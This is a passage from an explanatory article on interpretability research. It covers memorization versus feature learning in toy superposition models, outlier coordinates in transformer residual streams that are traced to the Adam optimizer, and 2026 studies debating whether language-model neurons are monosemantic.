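| Test loss in the intermediate regime | about 1.01 | up to 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences, though the original team suspected an unnoticed difference in settings. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, used 1,000 features, each active 1% of the time, and again found double descent. Double descent also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU on the hidden layer.

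Jermyn then considered two explanations for when a network starts to learn features. The one that fit the results better was that each feature must appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can tell it apart from the rest. At very different sparsities, features were learned once each had occurred about ten times in the dataset. In the original setup this corresponds to 10,000 examples, which lies between the thresholds in the table. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn doubted that repetition was the whole explanation. The other explanation was that weight decay keeps the weights too small to store more examples. Stronger weight decay should then make features appear at smaller dataset sizes, but changing it had no visible effect.

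Jermyn also found that a network can memorize particular examples while learning general features. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, one example that occurred five times occupied one corner of the pentagon, and four features occupied the others. When more than five examples were repeated often enough, the network stored five of them and no features. Repeating an example two or three times made no difference.

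A rough calculation shows why repetition matters. Learning a feature helps on the T(1 − S) examples that contain it. Memorizing an example that occurs R times helps with its n(1 − S) active features each time it occurs, where n is the total number of features. The two benefits are equal at R = T/n, whatever the sparsity S. The measured boundary was close to 0.4T/n in larger datasets and above T/n in smaller ones.

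### The intermediate regime

The disorder between the two regimes worried the Anthropic researchers because it might have been a counterexample to the idea that networks represent linear features in superposition. In Anthropic's July 2023 *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that the disorder came from a failure of optimization, which is hard in so few dimensions. They trained networks with a range of learning rates and found that memorization gave the lowest training loss on datasets of up to about 500,000 examples, while learning features gave a lower loss on larger ones. The switch is a first-order phase change, like the one between arrangements of two features in one dimension.

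The networks also gradually moved from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples with shared features as dataset size increased from about 1,000 to 500,000. Exact memorization fails in this range because examples share active features. Any two examples have about a 1% chance of sharing one, so in a dataset of 1,000, each example shares a feature with about ten others.

These results show that Jermyn's threshold of ten occurrences per feature describes what training tends to find under particular settings, not which solution fits the training data best. At 500,000 examples, each feature has occurred about 500 times. The networks that learned features from much smaller datasets had therefore missed a memorizing solution with a lower training loss. Anthropic presented the note as preliminary and expected such optimization failures to be much less common in realistic models.

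### Memorization outside the toy model

Olah looked for memorized examples in a network with 512 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The features of such a network are unknown, but the training examples are not, so their dimensionality can still be measured. Since a memorized digit will probably activate some general features too, Olah searched for the direction v that best isolates each example:

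D*_i = sup_v (v·h_i)² / Σ_j (v·h_j)²

Most digits had similar scores, but a few strange-looking ones scored almost 100 times higher. Hobbhahn replicated this result but found the measure hard to compute reliably. A high score is also weak evidence of memorization. When the hidden vectors span the whole space, D* equals h_iᵀ(Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ)⁻¹h_i, which statisticians call leverage. Leverage is high for any example with unusual activations, whether or not the network has memorized it. Olah described the result as "far from conclusive".

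Henighan and colleagues called their theory of memorization naive and left open whether it applies to real models. A direct test would be to search a language model for overlapping directions that each represent a single memorized passage. Research from 2025 and 2026 provides less direct evidence by measuring how much models memorize and locating the weights involved.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report the closest parallel to the double descent result. They trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalize, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, double descent began when the dataset contained more information than the model could store. They suggest that the model must then share information between examples, which leads it to generalize. This resembles the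 toy model's switch from representing examples to representing features, but Jermyn's threshold depended on how often features recurred. The measurements also use only the models' predictions, so they do not show how the models store what they memorize.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that transformers memorize sequences in a lookup table with one neuron per sequence. The paper's transformers memorized random 100-bit sequences at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, or one sequence for every 100 to 200 parameters. In a model 1,024 dimensions wide, each neuron has at least 1,024 incoming weights, so at that rate the model would store at least five sequences per neuron.

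They also located the memories in one-layer transformers. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and the model forgot the old set. When they restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the old set rose above chance. The attention layer appears to supply a reusable description of each sequence, and the MLP stores what comes next. From early in training, a linear classifier given only the attention outputs distinguished 1,000 sequences that the model had never seen with more than 80% accuracy. The MLP could therefore build a detector for each sequence from its inputs, although the experiment does not show that it does.

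*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found a less tidy mechanism in small transformers trained on four-digit addition with 5% of the training answers wrong. The models memorized the wrong answers and still added new numbers correctly. Even on the problems with wrong answers, the middle layers often computed the correct sum before the final layer replaced it. Memorization only slightly changed the neurons' general activation patterns. For one memorized problem, the most influential neuron's activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its behavior on other problems stayed largely the same. Disabling important attention heads weakened recall of the wrong answers only moderately, so Du and colleagues conclude that the models spread each memory over several inputs and intermediate results. In a large polygon, by contrast, slightly weakening the hidden vector erases a memory completely.

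Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues removed much of the memorized text from Pythia, a family of open pretrained language models, by changing a small set of influential parameters (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, 2026). They found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorization.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues edited three later layers of OLMo-2 7B, another open model. They started from the finding that changing the weights in certain directions sharply raises the loss on a memorized example. These directions differ between examples, so the loss averaged over many examples is nearly flat along them, but it remains curved along directions that many inputs use. When they removed the flat directions, exact recitation of memorized training text fell from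 99.9% to 3.4%, while scores on logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106% of their original level.

If a model stored each passage along its own direction, one would expect this kind of separation between weights used for single examples and weights used for many. But the edit also reduced arithmetic scores to 66–74% of their original level and fact-recall scores to 74–86%. The flat directions therefore contain more than memorized passages, and Merullo and colleagues consider memorization hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed.

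## What trained transformers show about coordinates and neurons

In theory, the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are as arbitrary as those of the toy model's hidden layer, while individual MLP neurons can matter. Experiments on trained models have complicated both claims.

### Unexpected outliers in the residual stream

The claim about the residual stream rests on the same symmetry as in the toy model. Leaving normalization aside, an MLP layer reads the stream r through one matrix and adds its result through another:

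r → r + W_out f(W_in r)

If we rotate the stream r to Rr and replace W_in with W_in Rᵀ and W_out with RW_out, the neurons receive the same inputs and the layer's output is rotated by R. If we make the corresponding change to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, the model's outputs stay identical, so no coordinate should stand out. A feature pointing in an arbitrary direction should contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates.

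Tim Dettmers found that this fails in practice. In large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream held values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these large values line up with the coordinates, leaving aside what they represent.

The experiment used a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, where a feature in a random direction puts only about 1/36 of its size on each coordinate. The test was to run the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and count the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. The count grew from earlier to later layers, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outliers, roughly 2% to 5% of its coordinates. Other thresholds gave similar results.

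To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis. For coordinates x₁, …, x_d with a mean near zero, this is

κ = (Σ_i x_i⁴/d) / (Σ_i x_i²/d)²

The kurtosis of an activation's coordinates should be 3 if no axis is special. You can pick a random direction by drawing each coordinate independently from a normal distribution and scaling the vector to length 1, because the joint distribution of those draws is the same after any rotation. The coordinates of a randomly oriented feature therefore resemble draws from a normal distribution. An activation is a weighted sum of features, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so its coordinates should have a normal distribution's kurtosis, which is 3. Outliers raise the kurtosis sharply. If 1,279 coordinates are draws from a standard normal distribution and one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

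The kurtosis of the model's activations, averaged over many tokens, was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because the features' own activations might be normally distributed.

### How elimination led to the optimizer

One possible cause was layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. The usual version subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. Both steps treat the axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does neither:

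x_i → αx_i / √(Σ_j x_j²/d)

Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so this operation treats all directions alike. The new model performed as well as the old one, but the outliers remained, and if anything the distribution had heavier tails.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. With the new normalizer, the trained model should work equally well in any rotated coordinate system unless rounding matters. To test this, the researchers multiplied the model's matrices by random rotations. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

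Precision could still matter during training, when gradients span many orders of magnitude, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the first, every layer used the same rotation, so all the layers computed in one set of coordinates while the stream carried information in another. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same coordinates. Both models learned essentially as well as the original, so transformers do not need special coordinates to train or work properly.

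In both models, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. The researchers then measured the activations after the rotation, just before the MLP. Their tails were as heavy as in the ordinary model when the layers shared a rotation, but small and mostly confined to the early layers when the rotations were independent. So the outliers appear in the coordinates in which the layers compute, and they grow large only when all the layers use the same coordinates. Limited precision in the stream does not explain this pattern.

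That left Adam, the optimizer that most language models use. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, dividing a running average of its gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, the learning rate η. A gradient of (1, 0) therefore gives a step of length η. Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71), gives a step of length √2 times η. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the gradient rotates the step without changing its length.

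Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not firmly conclude that Adam was the cause because their evidence came from ruling out other explanations. Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among operations that depend on the coordinates, but a mechanism they had not identified might also contribute. They left further experiments to others.

Two independent researchers later compared the optimizers directly by training the same 12-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison was practical only because the model was so small.

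This is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a model of that size. The symmetry argument still holds, because it concerns what a transformer can compute, not which of many equivalent solutions training reaches. It is still unclear how Adam produces the outliers, and any explanation must also account for why they are much weaker when each layer has its own coordinates.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

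MLP neurons raise the opposite problem, because features have a reason to line up with them but often seem not to. Elhage and colleagues (2022) blamed superposition and proposed three ways to deal with it: train models without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two by changing models so that the directions are easier to find. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues took the second approach in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. This second network rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

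Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the example of two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes showed. A successful sparse autoencoder does not prove superposition either. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition, and describes superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis.

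Some neurons may also look polysemantic only because researchers examine what activates them and not what they do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to a question about password cracking and to one about the Gospels. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the first word in the name of the program John the Ripper and the name of a Gospel writer. An automatically generated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, omits this effect.

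### The neuron studies of 2026

Neurons had compared badly with sparse autoencoders partly because earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP layer, after a matrix had mixed the neurons together and written the result into residual-stream coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the neurons before this mixing.

Researchers looked for the smallest set of units that would make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are". They ranked the units by their estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. They then tested the result on 40 other pairs. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which mix the neurons' activations. With a better way of estimating influence, about 200 neurons, counted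 separately at each position in a sentence, were enough to reproduce the model's preferences almost perfectly, a result comparable to that of sparse autoencoders. Small circuits for one grammatical task don't show what the same neurons do in other contexts, so this result alone cannot establish that they are monosemantic.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most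 generous measure.

Cammarata also revisited the vision network InceptionV1, where he and Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, which they took as a way of storing the car for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) says he now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. *Zoom In*, which he coauthored, had rejected a shared shape as the explanation.

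Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things. The toy networks did something similar only with correlated features, when they merged each pair into its sum. Independent synthetic features have no broader category to merge into, so the toy experiments may exaggerate how often a network short of space has to combine unrelated things.

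*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reported more systematic tests the following month. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which neurons affected each neuron and which ones it affected, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were polysemantic.

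AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model distinguished text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely contains anything close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage the method could have repaired.

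Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows program, looked instead at what neurons write. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against the kind of asymmetric superposition seen in the absolute-value network, where one neuron wrote to two features' outputs. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A representation can therefore be spread over many neurons with related meanings. In *Part 2* of the same work, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

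### What the results refute

Together, these studies undermine the idea that a typical MLP neuron is an arbitrary mixture of features that researchers must separate before they can study the neuron. They do not refute superposition in the residual stream. The main model in *Toy Models of Superposition* has no neurons in its hidden layer, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP. Evidence about neurons is more relevant to the toy networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer.

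If anything, cleaner neurons make superposition in the residual stream more likely. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in all, writing to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. If every neuron wrote a different feature that later layers used, the stream would have to carry 112 features per dimension. The true number could be far lower, because many neurons may write similar features and later layers may not use all of them.

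Linda Linsefors (2026) defends this division in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She argues that the stream uses some form of compression based on nearly perpendicular directions, while the MLP neurons do not, because the stream needs it much more. In her view, superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into parts and finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. Her argument concerns well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression.

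Neurons did share computation in the absolute-value network, so Linsefors's argument depends on how much interference harms performance in real transformers. The count of active parts supports the argument only if VPD finds all of them.

Even if each neuron represented a single feature, interference would make a model's weights harder to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons as polysemantic. It separately argues that because features have to interact through the residual stream, even a perfect list of features would leave interference weights like those in the toy circuits. Some of these weights link features that never occur together.

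### Weak activations and the choice of threshold

Other researchers doubted how much had changed. Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

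A more specific objection comes from the toy models, where many neurons in the absolute-value network looked monosemantic only at their strongest activations. The Goodfire results are also clearest for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues answer that weak activations have little effect, as the 2.9% rise in loss suggests. But superposition is most useful for rare features, and average loss is a poor measure of their effect. If discarding weak activations added 3 nats (the unit of loss) on one token in 1,000, the average would rise by only 0.003 nats.

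The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) proposes repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. Interpretability is most valuable for predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs like these.

The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation researchers include. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and one for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and Trump's associates. Researchers have to judge whether each of these neurons has one job, and whether a neuron that responds to the same idiom in two languages does. Considering only strong activations, in small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not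 arbitrary mixtures. He regards any single score as a rough guide.

The sparsity figure depends just as much on which neurons researchers count. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left intact a shared expert that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, counting the shared expert. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

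The group also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

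With counts this high, explaining a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one has a clear description. The counts do not measure superposition, however, because a larger model may use more features on each token.
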